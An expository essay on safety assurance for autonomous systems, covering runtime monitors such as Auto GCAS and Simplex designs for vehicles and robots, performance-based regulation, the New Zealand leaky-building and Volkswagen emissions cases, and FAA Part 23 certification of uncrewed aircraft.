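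In 1995, researchers studied when pilots would consider an automatic recovery unnecessary. They had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. For each recovery, they measured the "time available", which is the number of seconds left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. They set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time available does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

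This rule barely reduces mission performance, because the system takes control only on paths that an alert pilot would not follow. Some conflict between safety and performance remains. Pilots who need to fly very low can select a mode with smaller buffers, which interferes less but also gives them less protection.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The monitor improved both kinds of performance on that flight, since without it the pilot would have died and the aircraft would have been lost. The rescue shows the arrangement working outside a simulator after the main controller, in this case the pilot, had failed completely, though a single rescue does not establish an accident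 rate.

### When the monitor has to see

Auto GCAS's monitor can look up hills on a map because they don't move, but a delivery vehicle's monitor has to detect parked cars and children as it drives. If it needs a neural network to do so, the monitor, which everyone relies on for safety, will itself contain an unverifiable component.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that avoids this problem by asking less of the monitor. The monitor does not have to know what an obstacle is, only that something is there. It uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional program that groups the measured points into objects. Because the program is simple geometry, engineers can prove when it works. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies

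*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program's settings.

With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 metres, the monitor is certain to detect a 50-centimetre-tall obstacle up to 40 metres away and a 30-centimetre-tall one up to 20 metres away. In the stopping-distance formula for the driverless car, these ranges allow speeds of about 69 and 46 km/h. Somebody must therefore choose the smallest obstacle the guarantee has to cover, and this choice determines the car's top speed.

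In Perception Simplex, the monitor compares the obstacles it detects with those the neural network detects. If the network has missed an obstacle that the monitor classifies as critical, the monitor brings the vehicle to a complete stop. This is safe within the design's assumptions, but conservative in two ways. The monitor has no lane information, so it may stop the vehicle for a car parked harmlessly in the next lane. Stopping is also its only response, even where the vehicle could easily steer round the obstacle.

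The proof also assumes that obstacles stand still. Bansal and colleagues note that it remains valid for obstacles moving away, and they suggest motorways with separated carriageways as a suitable setting. A suburb would be unsuitable because children and dogs may run into the road. To account for them, the monitor would have to predict their behaviour, which would make it about as hard to verify as the controller it was supposed to check. NASA calls this consideration "assurance efficacy". A monitor is not worthwhile if it is harder to assure than the design it replaces, and the maker may then do better to use a simpler main controller that needs no monitor.

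### Letting the two layers exchange information

Synergistic Simplex keeps the lidar monitor and tries to make it less conservative by letting the verified safety layer and the learned layer exchange information.

The safety layer warns the learned layer before overriding it. When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the action violates, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and the learned layer plans again. If the new action passes the check, the vehicle carries it out, for example by changing lane. If not, the vehicle brakes. Perception Simplex is the special case in which the learned layer doesn't get a second attempt.

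The safety theorem for this link rests on three assumptions:

- Whenever the safety layer's check approves an action, the action really does satisfy the constraints.
- The vehicle starts in a set of states from which the backup always has a safe action available, and this action keeps it in the set.
- The safety layer is operating within the conditions for which engineers proved it.

The proof is then short, because the vehicle carries out the original or revised action only if that action has passed the check, and otherwise carries out the backup's action, which is assumed to be safe. But the theorem covers one decision at a time. For the vehicle to stay safe over a whole journey, the constraints must also ensure that after every approved action the backup can still keep the vehicle safe, as the check in the Simplex architecture does. Bansal and colleagues require this of the backup's action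 but do not state it explicitly for the learned layer's actions.

Passing information from the learned layer to the safety layer is more controversial, because safety standards do not normally allow a verified component to depend on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues do this for lane positions. If the neural network places an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, the safety layer brakes as before. If the obstacle is in an adjacent lane, the safety layer only releases the throttle, and it ignores anything farther away.

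A graph of how errors spread through the software determines which outputs the safety layer may use. The monitor is meant to catch errors in obstacle detection, so the safety layer may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, since one error there could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor. It also may not use functions that depend on the detector, because that would create a loop that the analysis cannot handle. It may use functions that do neither, such as lane detection.

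Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to an unsafe driving decision, *f*₂ the same probability for an obstacle the detector has missed when there is no monitor, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. If only the obstacle detector fails, the probability of an unsafe decision is *f*₂ without a monitor and zero with either version of Simplex. If both detectors fail, it is

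- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ without a monitor,
- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

For example, if *f*₁ and *f*₃ are 0.5 and *f*₂ is 0.8, the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. In this case, sharing the lane information loses half of the protection that Perception Simplex provided. Bansal and colleagues call the increase in risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety once lane detection fails. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which every Simplex design assumes will work.

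The comparison with brakes is generous, because engineers can test brakes against a specification and low sun does not make brakes fail. The two detectors are independent in the graph because neither uses the other's output, but both use the same camera and lidar data, so bad light or heavy spray might make them fail together. The safety the design gives up therefore depends on how often both fail at once. The graph does not include that frequency, and the theorem does not depend on it, because the theorem covers only cases in which lane detection is correct.

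### Results in simulation

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane-sharing link in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a neural network called TransFuser++ as the main controller. To imitate a detector that misses an obstacle completely, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the vehicle's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

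| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both monitors prevented every collision. The vehicle with lane information completed six more routes than the one without, a large gain even for so few runs. Compared with the unmonitored network, it still completed three fewer routes in ten and took 44 per cent longer on those it did complete. High performance and strong guarantees therefore still competed in this experiment, though much less with lane information, despite Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that they "need not be competing objectives".

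The next-lane test also unfairly favored the unmonitored network, which was replaying commands from an empty road. It therefore ignored the obstacle, which happened to be the best response. When the obstacle was in its own lane, ignoring it caused a crash every time. Because the experimenters injected a fault in every run, the results do not measure how much monitoring reduces performance in ordinary driving, when the detector usually works and the monitor has less need to intervene.

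When the obstacle was in its own lane, neither monitored vehicle completed the route, because the experimenters ended each run once the vehicle had stopped. TransFuser++ cannot accept outside constraints, so they used a different simulator, nuPlan, to test the other link, which gives the learned layer a second attempt. There the vehicle completed 29 of 39 routes. This is encouraging, but it can't be compared directly with zero out of ten in CARLA, because both the simulator and the planner were different. The nuPlan planner succeeded when it happened to begin its lane change before reaching the braking zone. Nobody has yet tested the two links together in one vehicle.

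### A robot on a real pavement

Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex design on a physical robot built for a job like the imaginary delivery vehicle's. The robot has to follow a path along a pavement without straying more than 1 metre to either side. They tried two ways of making the monitor less conservative.

A monitor can restrict the unverified controller less if it takes account of the path ahead. Whether a backup controller can bring the robot back in time depends on how sharply the path bends. A monitor that must allow for every possible bend can permit only the states that are recoverable on all of them, which is a small set. Jäger and colleagues worked out the recoverable states for each range of curvature in advance, and their monitor considers only the bends the robot is about to meet.

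A robot can also have more than one backup controller. The two backups here are versions of a standard path-following program. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. The main controller may continue as long as at least one backup could still recover. After a switch, the slower backup can begin the recovery and hand over to the faster one when the error is small enough.

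The first test was a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. Each run reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds, which drove the robot off the path. With both backups, the monitor let the robot stray an average of 0.439 metres before stepping in, compared with 0.406 metres with only the slower backup and 0.392 with only the faster one. Having both therefore gave the main controller 8 to 12 per cent more room than either backup alone. The guarantee held in all 4,000 runs, with the robot never straying more than 0.982 metres.

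It did not hold on the real robot at first. In the simulation, the monitor needed to check only one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by as much as 11.44 metres. The equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration, so by the time the monitor reacted, the robot could no longer recover.

Jäger and colleagues dealt with this by making the monitor look farther ahead. With a half-second lookahead, the robot stayed within its limit when it had either backup alone, but with both backups it broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, once by 11 centimetres. Having both backups had given the main controller the most room in simulation, but here it led to violations when the monitor switched directly to the faster backup. With a lookahead of three-quarters of a second there were no violations, and the robot never strayed more than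 0.68 metres, which left about a third of the permitted width on each side unused. The extra room gained in simulation was about 3 to 5 centimetres, while the margin needed for an imperfect model was about 30. A better model would probably improve mission performance more than a third backup would. Jäger and colleagues plan to include slip and delays in the proof.

In a final test, Jäger and colleagues used a neural network that had learned to steer by imitating a human operator, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead. The robot drove an urban test track three times. Apart from false alarms at the start and end of the route, the monitor intervened once per run on average, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. They did not drive the track without the monitor for comparison, but interruptions this short can hardly have slowed the robot much. The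 monitor also needed little computing time, taking 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, in a 50-millisecond control cycle.

Three runs are far too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that when the main controller is competent, a monitor reduces performance only slightly because it rarely has to intervene. The large losses in the CARLA tests came from a main controller that the experimenters had deliberately blinded.

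### Traffic lights with and without a safety constraint

*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison of the same controller with and without its constraint. The controller operates the traffic lights at 16 simulated junctions and learned by trial and error, receiving a "reward" for keeping traffic moving. The constraint rules out actions that would take the traffic too far from an uncongested state. Removing the constraint raised the reward from 15.1 to 16.2 and lowered the "safety" score from 95.2 to 71.4 per cent.

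The safety score in this experiment is the share of simulated episodes in which the controller always stayed within three limits: an average queue of at most 50 vehicles, a longest wait of at most 120 seconds, and a throughput of at least 80 per cent of a baseline. In the terms used for the delivery vehicle, these are all measures of mission performance, and none of them measures crashes. The experiment therefore shows what must be given up to make good performance more reliable, but not what must be given up to prevent injuries. The constraint is also part of the learned system and relies on a learned model of traffic, unlike the separately verified monitor in a Simplex design.

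The loss in performance is hard to express as a percentage because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. The fall from 16.2 to 15.1 is about 7 per cent, but measured from the −45.2 that ordinary lights on fixed timings score, the constrained controller keeps more than 98 per cent of the unconstrained controller's improvement. The reward also includes a penalty for breaking the limits, which the unconstrained controller incurs more often, so the loss in traffic flow alone is probably larger than 1.1. But the reward of 15.1 has a margin of error of 1.7 either way, so the true difference may be close to zero.

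Chandra and colleagues say their results show that "rigorous guarantees need not sacrifice performance", because the complete system scores higher than PPO, a widely used learning method without a safety constraint, on both reward (15.1 against 12.8) and safety (95.2 against 69 per cent). But PPO also lacks their system's traffic forecasts, so the comparison does not isolate the constraint's effect. Another of their tests is better evidence that the two scores can improve together. When they kept the constraint but stopped giving the controller information about how uncertain the forecasts were, the reward fell from 15.1 to 11.8 and the safety score from 95.2 to 88 per cent. This drop in reward was three times the drop caused by the constraint.

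## Requirements that fix the result and leave the design open

Runtime assurance lets a maker leave the main controller unverified, but it still fixes much of the design, because the vehicle must have a monitor, a backup controller and a means of switching to it. A regulator can leave more of the design open with a performance-based requirement, which states what a system must achieve and lets its maker decide how. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a summary of a workshop with officials from a dozen American agencies, traces the idea to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a shipbuilder to make a ship "tight" but gave no instructions for doing so.

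### The parts of the requirement

An inspector needs more than the word "tight". May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, gives such a rule two elements, a threshold of acceptable performance and a means of verifying that the system has met it. A requirement about a rate of harm needs six parts:

- **Quantity:** what the inspector counts, such as serious injuries.
- **Threshold:** how many are acceptable.
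- **Exposure:** what the count is divided by, such as kilometres, hours or deliveries.
- **Operational domain:** the conditions in which the limit applies.
- **Confidence:** how sure the inspector must be that the true rate is below the threshold.
- **Verifier:** who collects the evidence and who judges it.

For the delivery vehicle, the requirement might read: "On mapped residential streets, in daylight, without snow and at no more than 25 kilometres an hour, the vehicle shall cause no more than one serious injury per 100 million kilometres. An inspectorate that the maker neither chooses nor pays shall confirm this with 95 per cent confidence from complete driving and injury records."

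Each part of the requirement closes a loophole. If it set no confidence level, the maker could offer its million kilometres without a serious injury as proof. At 95 per cent confidence, a vehicle exactly at the limit has only a one-in-twenty chance of passing, and the maker needs about 300 million such kilometres.

The choice of exposure measure matters too. If a requirement limits injuries per kilometre, a maker could halve its rate by doubling its distance with empty vehicles on deserted streets, while still injuring just as many people per parcel delivered. Counting injuries per delivery would prevent this.

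An average over the whole domain can also hide a dangerous place. Suppose that 1 per cent of the driving is near schools, where the vehicle injures people at 50 times the permitted rate, and that it injures people at half the permitted rate everywhere else. The average is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.995 times the permitted rate, so the vehicle passes.

Regulators can base the threshold on tolerable risk or on what existing technology can achieve. Many dislike stating a tolerable risk in public. In a survey that May cites, only 20 per cent of officials who help write building codes were comfortable naming an acceptable number of deaths.

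### Other rules with the same aim

The town could try to prevent the same injuries with quite different rules:

| Kind of rule | Rule for the delivery vehicle | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Fit an approved lidar sensor to the front bumper | The sensor |
| Process | Trace every safety requirement to a test, and have a second engineer review it | The development records |
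| Management-based | Identify the vehicle's hazards, plan how to control them, and revise the plan every year | The plan, and whether the maker follows it |
| Goal-based | Do not endanger other road users | The maker's argument and evidence |
| Performance-based | Cause at most one serious injury per 100 million kilometres, in the stated conditions | The injury rate |

A process rule gives every maker the same development steps. A management-based rule, a term from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation*, requires each firm to study its own risks and decide how to control them. American meat plants have worked under one since 1997. Each plant identifies where contamination could get in, sets limits at those points and monitors them. According to May, government inspectors also test the meat against an enforceable limit for *Salmonella*, which adds a performance-based requirement.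 Both requirements need enforcement to work. Inspectors failed to act on repeated problems at a ConAgra plant from January 2001 until summer 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of beef.

A goal-based rule also leaves the design open, but the goal may have no agreed measure. The consultancy NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation* cites the UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. Nobody expects a car to be free of security weaknesses, so the maker has to show that it has a working system for finding and managing them. NCC Group contrasts this with emissions rules, which depend on a representative and repeatable measurement. A goal such as "Do not endanger other road users" becomes a performance-based requirement only when somebody decides what to count and how much of it to allow.

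The boundary between rules about results and rules about design is also blurred. Coglianese and Nash compare two rules for vegetation beside a railway line. One requires the railway to keep it from becoming "a fire hazard", and the other to keep it at least three feet from the track. The second is easier to enforce but leaves the railway less choice. Similarly, a regulator could require the delivery vehicle to stop within 8 metres when a child-sized dummy steps out in front of it. (At 25 kilometres an hour, with half a second to react and braking at 6 m/s², it needs about 7.5 metres.) An inspector could check this in an afternoon, whereas confirming the injury rate takes hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving. But the town wants fewer injured children, and stopping for a dummy is only one of the things that help achieve that.

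Regulators use the term "performance-based" loosely. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules by whether they specify actions or results, and whether they address the whole problem or one contributor to it. It lists "performance-based" as a common label for both limits on a particular output and rules that make firms manage their own risks.

### Luck, side effects and new designs

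Suppose two vehicles have each driven 10 million kilometres without a serious injury. In the long run, one would injure somebody every 100 million kilometres and the other every 10 million. The safer vehicle had a 90 per cent chance of such a record, and the more dangerous one 37 per cent. A regulator who looks only at the records has to treat them alike. The requirement above limits the long-run rate, which these records are too short to establish, so neither vehicle passes yet. Over 300 million kilometres, the more dangerous vehicle would injure about 30 people, and its record would be very unlikely to look safe by chance.

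Luck can also make a vehicle's true injury rate low, for a reason its maker doesn't know about. For instance, people in one suburb may park in their drives, so children never step out from between parked cars. The vehicle meets the requirement, and it should, since people on these streets are as safe as the town wanted. But if residents start parking on the street, its record will no longer be a good guide. If a vehicle was designed to cope with hidden pedestrians, its maker has a reason to expect the rate to stay low. Evidence about the design is therefore still useful under a rule about results, because it helps people judge how well a record predicts results in new conditions.

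A compliant design can also do harm. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese describes an American rule requiring medicines and hazardous household products to come in containers that children could not open. Many adults also had trouble opening the containers, so they left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators also tested car air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and manufacturers passed the test with air bags that endangered children and smaller adults. The delivery vehicle might meet its limit on injuries but regularly block ambulances, because no requirement covers that.

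A new design has no record to judge, so somebody has to predict its performance. Participants in Coglianese and Nash's workshop thought this made performance-based rules much harder to apply than where an instrument can measure emissions continuously. Under the performance-based code of the American National Fire Protection Association, for example, designers evaluate a building in eight fire scenarios, but May reports that critics doubt the models, partly because nobody can reliably predict how people will behave in a fire. One workshop participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own model too favorably. A regulator can guard against this by dictating the model, but then the firm loses some of the freedom that the rule was meant to give it.

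### The case for fixing the result

The main argument for such rules is that makers know more about their products than regulators do. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* gives the example of an emissions limit, which lets a carmaker adjust the fuel mixture, build a lighter car or clean the exhaust, whichever costs it least. A rule that required one of these methods would cost some firms more, might not work well for others, and would need rewriting whenever somebody invented a better one. For the delivery vehicle, a rule that required lidar would shut out a maker whose vehicles used cameras and radar instead and injured fewer people.

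Fixing the result also makes regulators state what they want. Several participants in Coglianese and Nash's workshop said prescriptive rules could be a "fig leaf", because a design can follow them without anyone knowing how safe it is. Rushby's conundrum about the 45 extra objectives for aviation software is an example of this problem.

The savings may be uneven. A large firm can afford to develop and test an alternative design, but some small firms would prefer to be told what to do. May adds that regulators might spend more on enforcement, and that a firm has little incentive to do better than the threshold.

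There is little evidence on whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Coglianese and Nash searched the academic literature and asked both the workshop's participants and an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing performance-based rules with other kinds. More than a decade later, Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, still called the reasons for using them "largely theoretical and conjectural". The case against them relies on a few well-documented failures, which show how such rules can go wrong but not how often they do.

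### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a code meant to encourage innovation and efficiency. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* dates the code to 1 January 1993. Builders began to use new kinds of wall cladding. NZ Herald reports that these claddings and untreated timber frames performed badly in the country's wet weather. Water got in and the frames rotted. May (2004) gives early estimates of up to 18,000 affected homes. The British trade magazine Building later reported an official figure of 89,000, a quarter of the new homes built between 1992 and 2002. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimated liability of NZ$11.3 billion.

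May's account points to weaknesses in several parts of the requirement. The official inquiries found that the code had no objective for shelter and too little detail on keeping out moisture, so the quantity was vague. Verification was worse, because the law did not require inspections during construction, and developers could choose between the local authority and a private certifier or build where the authority was lenient. Many certifiers were poorly trained, and neither they nor the authorities could judge how an unfamiliar cladding would perform. No certifier could avoid the delay between approving a wall and finding out whether it leaked.

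May does not blame the performance-based approach itself. Similar claddings also leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. But Vancouver's regulators suspended use of the claddings until the code was updated, and May thinks New Zealand's old rules would very likely have let officials deal with the problem before it became a crisis. This concedes more than he suggests, because under a prescriptive code builders usually need special permission to use an unlisted material, so somebody has to consider it before it is on thousands of houses.

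A contributor to the trade magazine Building Today defends the code more bluntly: "Not one leaky building complied". If so, the stated result was adequate and builders failed to achieve it. But officials and certifiers had approved the buildings, so this defense doesn't help the owners much, and it supports May's conclusion that accountability for results is the "Achilles' heel" of the approach. New Zealand's government seems to have drawn a similar lesson. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, it adopted a more conservative but still performance-based system in 2004.

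### Meeting the target without the result

In New Zealand, nobody measured the result properly. American regulators did measure car emissions, but in a laboratory, and Volkswagen exploited the difference between laboratory tests and driving on the road.

The regulator wants a car's emissions on the road to stay below a limit. Because road conditions vary, it runs the car through a fixed driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory, and the car passes if the emissions measured there do not exceed the limit. The laboratory measurement is a proxy for road emissions, and it is useful only while the car behaves the same way in both places. If the engine's computer can detect the test, the manufacturer can control laboratory and road emissions separately.

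Volkswagen's software did recognise the test. It turned the emissions controls fully on only during testing, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which help form harmful ozone. The law expressly prohibited such "defeat devices". Volkswagen's motive was mission performance. Some of Volkswagen's diesel engines could not meet the limits without performing worse on the road, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

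The discovery was partly an accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University engineers who did the testing. It therefore commissioned tests of diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were strict. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results.

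The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on set routes in California. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that they drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways, and tested two on rollers as well. On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The engineers delivered their report in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but its engineers did not admit to using a defeat device until 3 September 2015, after regulators had demanded an explanation. By then the company had evaded the rule for nearly seven years.

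American regulators had seen something similar in the 1990s. Makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test at particular speeds and loads. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how the engines met the limit under those conditions but switched to a more fuel-efficient, dirtier mode on long drives. They put the excess at over a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The makers denied using defeat devices, and the regulator settled with them. A writer for the Independent Institute objects that the engines met the regulator's standard exactly, by the regulator's own test. That is a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but it also shows the weakness of the rule, because a maker could pass the test without cheating and still miss its purpose.

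The maker of the delivery vehicle could do the same with the child-sized dummy. If its engineers train the obstacle detector on thousands of pictures of that dummy, the vehicle will reliably stop for it but may still miss a child in a raincoat. The limit on the injury rate is harder to satisfy this way because there is no separate test for the vehicle to recognise. The maker could still record serious injuries as minor ones or fail to keep some of the logs.

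### Remedies

If a car behaves differently in the laboratory, the obvious answer is to measure it in real use. ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements from 15 diesel cars, covering 97 trips and more than 6,400 kilometres, while a European working group was preparing to add road tests to the approval of new cars. Such tests work for exhaust gases because an engine emits them all the time, but injuries are much rarer. A delivery vehicle exactly at its limit would have about one chance in 16,000 of seriously injuring anyone in 6,400 kilometres. Road results are also harder to compare. Daniel Carder, one of the West Virginia engineers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that the United States had no standard for road tests of light vehicles, which ruled out an absolute comparison with the laboratory.

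When harm is too rare to measure directly, regulators can count more frequent warning signs. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, counts unplanned reactor shutdowns and the hours that safety systems are out of action. For the delivery vehicle, the equivalent might be emergency stops near pedestrians. But these warning signs are also proxies, and the maker could reduce emergency stops by making the detector less sensitive, which would cause the vehicle to hit more people.

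An independent verifier makes it harder for a firm to hide bad results. The people who exposed Volkswagen's emissions worked for neither the company nor the regulator. But they found the fraud by chance, and similar cheating by another manufacturer might go undetected. New Zealand's private certifiers were also separate from the builders, but this did not ensure that they were competent. A verifier also needs funding, access to the product and its records, and a client willing to accept unfavorable results.

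Regulators can also vary their tests so that a maker cannot prepare for them. In 2015 the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding checks for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. This makes evasion riskier, but inspectors can look only for tricks they have thought of, and the rules grow in number. *The mirage of performance based regulations*, a blog post by the compliance company Nimonik, describes how the EPA added one prescriptive test procedure after another to prevent gaming. Enough of these procedures may leave a maker little freedom in its design.

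Using several measures at once helps limit side effects. Regulators now test air bags with dummies of different sizes, and they require medicine containers that adults can open and children cannot. In both cases, they added the missing measure after people had been hurt. Town officials could add a limit on blocked ambulances to the delivery vehicle's requirement, but they would first have to recognize that the vehicle might block them.

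Heavy penalties are meant to deter violations that inspectors miss. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours well-designed performance standards, recommends considering them where evasion is likely or would do great damage. Volkswagen could survive a judgment of 14.7 billion dollars, but several large building firms in New Zealand went into receivership because they expected to have to repair the houses they had built. The threat of liability had not prevented the damage, and the firms could not pay for all of it.

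A regulator can also keep a prescriptive rule and allow exceptions. Coglianese and Nash describe "equivalency clauses", which let a firm use a different design if it can show that the design performs as well as the prescribed one. A small maker can fit the approved lidar, and a more ambitious one can try something else. The regulator doesn't have to name an acceptable number of injuries. But the ambitious maker has to prove that its vehicle is as safe as one with the approved lidar, and it may be that nobody has measured how safe that is.

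## How aviation shows that a stated result has been met

Aviation regulators now write many of their rules as results, so they have had to settle how a manufacturer proves that an unfamiliar design is safe enough. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote Part 23, the American airworthiness rules for small aeroplanes, in Amendment 64, published at the end of 2016 and effective in 2017. Most of the rules in Part 23 now state an outcome, and separate documents set out how an applicant can show that a design achieves it.

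### A seaplane with a leaking float

The old section 23.751 required each main float of a seaplane to provide 80 per cent more buoyancy than it needed to carry its share of the weight. Each float also had to have at least four watertight compartments of about equal volume, and enough of them to give reasonable assurance that the aeroplane would not capsize if any two flooded.

The new section 23.2310 keeps the 80 per cent requirement but applies it to the aeroplane as a whole. Its only other requirement is that the aeroplane stay afloat at rest in calm water, without capsizing, after likely flooding of a float or hull. It does not specify compartments, so a maker could fill the floats with foam instead.

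The change from design figures to results is only partial, since the old rule already contained a result and the new one still contains a design figure. The old figures did not guarantee the result. A float with four equal compartments and exactly 80 per cent spare buoyancy can carry only 90 per cent of its share of the weight when two compartments are flooded. With five equal compartments, it could carry 108 per cent.

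Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements*, describe three steps from such a rule to an approval:

1. The certification basis is the rule itself, which states the safe outcome.
2. The means of compliance is a set of specific criteria that a design must meet to achieve the outcome.
3. The method of compliance is the analysis, test or inspection that shows the design meets the criteria.

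For most of Part 23, an applicant can take the criteria from industry standards. FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) accepts a standard from ASTM International, which also publishes the runtime-assurance standard F3269, as a means of compliance for 65 sections. The accepted standard does not cover seaplane buoyancy, so the FAA lets applicants use the old sections on floats and hulls, including 23.751, or propose another means of compliance.

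The four compartments therefore reappear one level below the rule, as an option. An applicant who chooses them can calculate the volumes from drawings, flood two compartments in a test and give the results to the FAA, which then decides whether the aeroplane complies. An applicant who uses foam no longer needs an exemption from the rule, but must persuade the FAA to accept new criteria, such as how much water the foam may soak up over twenty years.

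Throughout Part 23, detailed requirements return at this step. The accepted standard refers to more specialised ones for fuel tanks, propellers, structures and so on, and the FAA amended several of them. For example, the mounts of an engine behind and above the seats must withstand 18 times the force of gravity in the forward direction. The FAA also rejected ASTM's tables of which equipment requirements apply to which aeroplanes, and kept that decision for itself. Following the standards is voluntary.

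The FAA also based the level of safety in Amendment 64 on the previous version's requirements, raising it only for loss of control and icing. This meant the FAA did not have to name a tolerable risk for every hazard, because decades of flying had shown roughly how safe the old designs were.

Aeroplanes without pilots have no such history. The standards the FAA has accepted are meant for traditional designs, and the agency warns that makers of uncrewed or vertical take-off aircraft may have to propose their own means of compliance.

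### Rules about a pilot who is not there

Many Part 23 rules mention a pilot or flight crew, and a maker of uncrewed aircraft has to work out what those rules require when nobody is on board. Cook and colleagues wrote their paper for AC377, ASTM's committee on autonomy in aviation. For each rule, they identify the hazard it addresses and restate the rule as a "safety intent", the outcome it was written to secure. They then look for a way an uncrewed aircraft could achieve the same outcome.

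| Subject of the rule | Safety intent | Possible proof for an uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A pilot can keep the aircraft within its limits without exceptional skill or strength | Flight tests show that the automatic controls make inputs of the right size |
| Landing | The aircraft stops within its published distance | Analysis and flight tests show repeatable landings across the permitted conditions |
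| Fire | The pilot can put out a fire without leaving the seat | A ground test of automatic detection and suppression |
| Propeller | The propeller cannot prevent anyone from controlling the aircraft | The remote pilot is out of its reach, but the flight computers may need protection |

About 41 per cent of the rules examined concern information passing between the crew and the aircraft, and these change most when the crew is removed. Another 22 per cent concern aerodynamics and change much less because, for example, a tail has to be large enough whether a person or a computer moves the controls.

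The method also deals with failures that a pilot used to handle. Analysts classify each failure by its effects, from minor to catastrophic, and worse classes have stricter limits on how often the failure may occur. Suppose a failure counts as minor because the pilot can correct it, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Without the pilot it may be catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁷, ten thousand times stricter. Cook and colleagues use this example to argue against a proposal to make every limit ten times stricter for uncrewed aircraft. The proposal would tighten limits on failures that a pilot could never have helped with, and tighten this one far too little.

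That argument is good where the analysts have recorded what the pilot does. But pilots also cope with situations that nobody foresaw, and reclassifying the listed failures does not address those missing from the list. The mobility scooter posed the same problem for the imaginary delivery vehicle. Cook and colleagues concede that the difficult part is showing that the list of functions is complete, and that no industry guidelines yet cover the variety of conditions in which such aircraft would fly.

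They nevertheless conclude that regulators can apply the existing rules to many uncrewed aircraft without writing new ones, apart from some special conditions. This conclusion suits most of the contributors, who work for companies that build or want to build such aircraft. But a sceptic can check it line by line in their table of rules.

### More rigour where more is at stake

The proof that regulators demand depends on the risk an aircraft poses to the public. FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) describes a "safety continuum", along which oversight becomes more vigorous as that risk grows. According to Cook and colleagues, a maker of small drones that fly in separate airspace may be able to rely on safe flight hours alone, while a larger aircraft that shares its airspace needs a mixture of flight hours, formal checks on design and development, and limits on how it may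 operate.

In aviation, a safety record therefore counts as sufficient proof mainly where a failure would do little harm. This is partly because the failure rates that regulators accept for larger aircraft are too low to confirm in a test programme.

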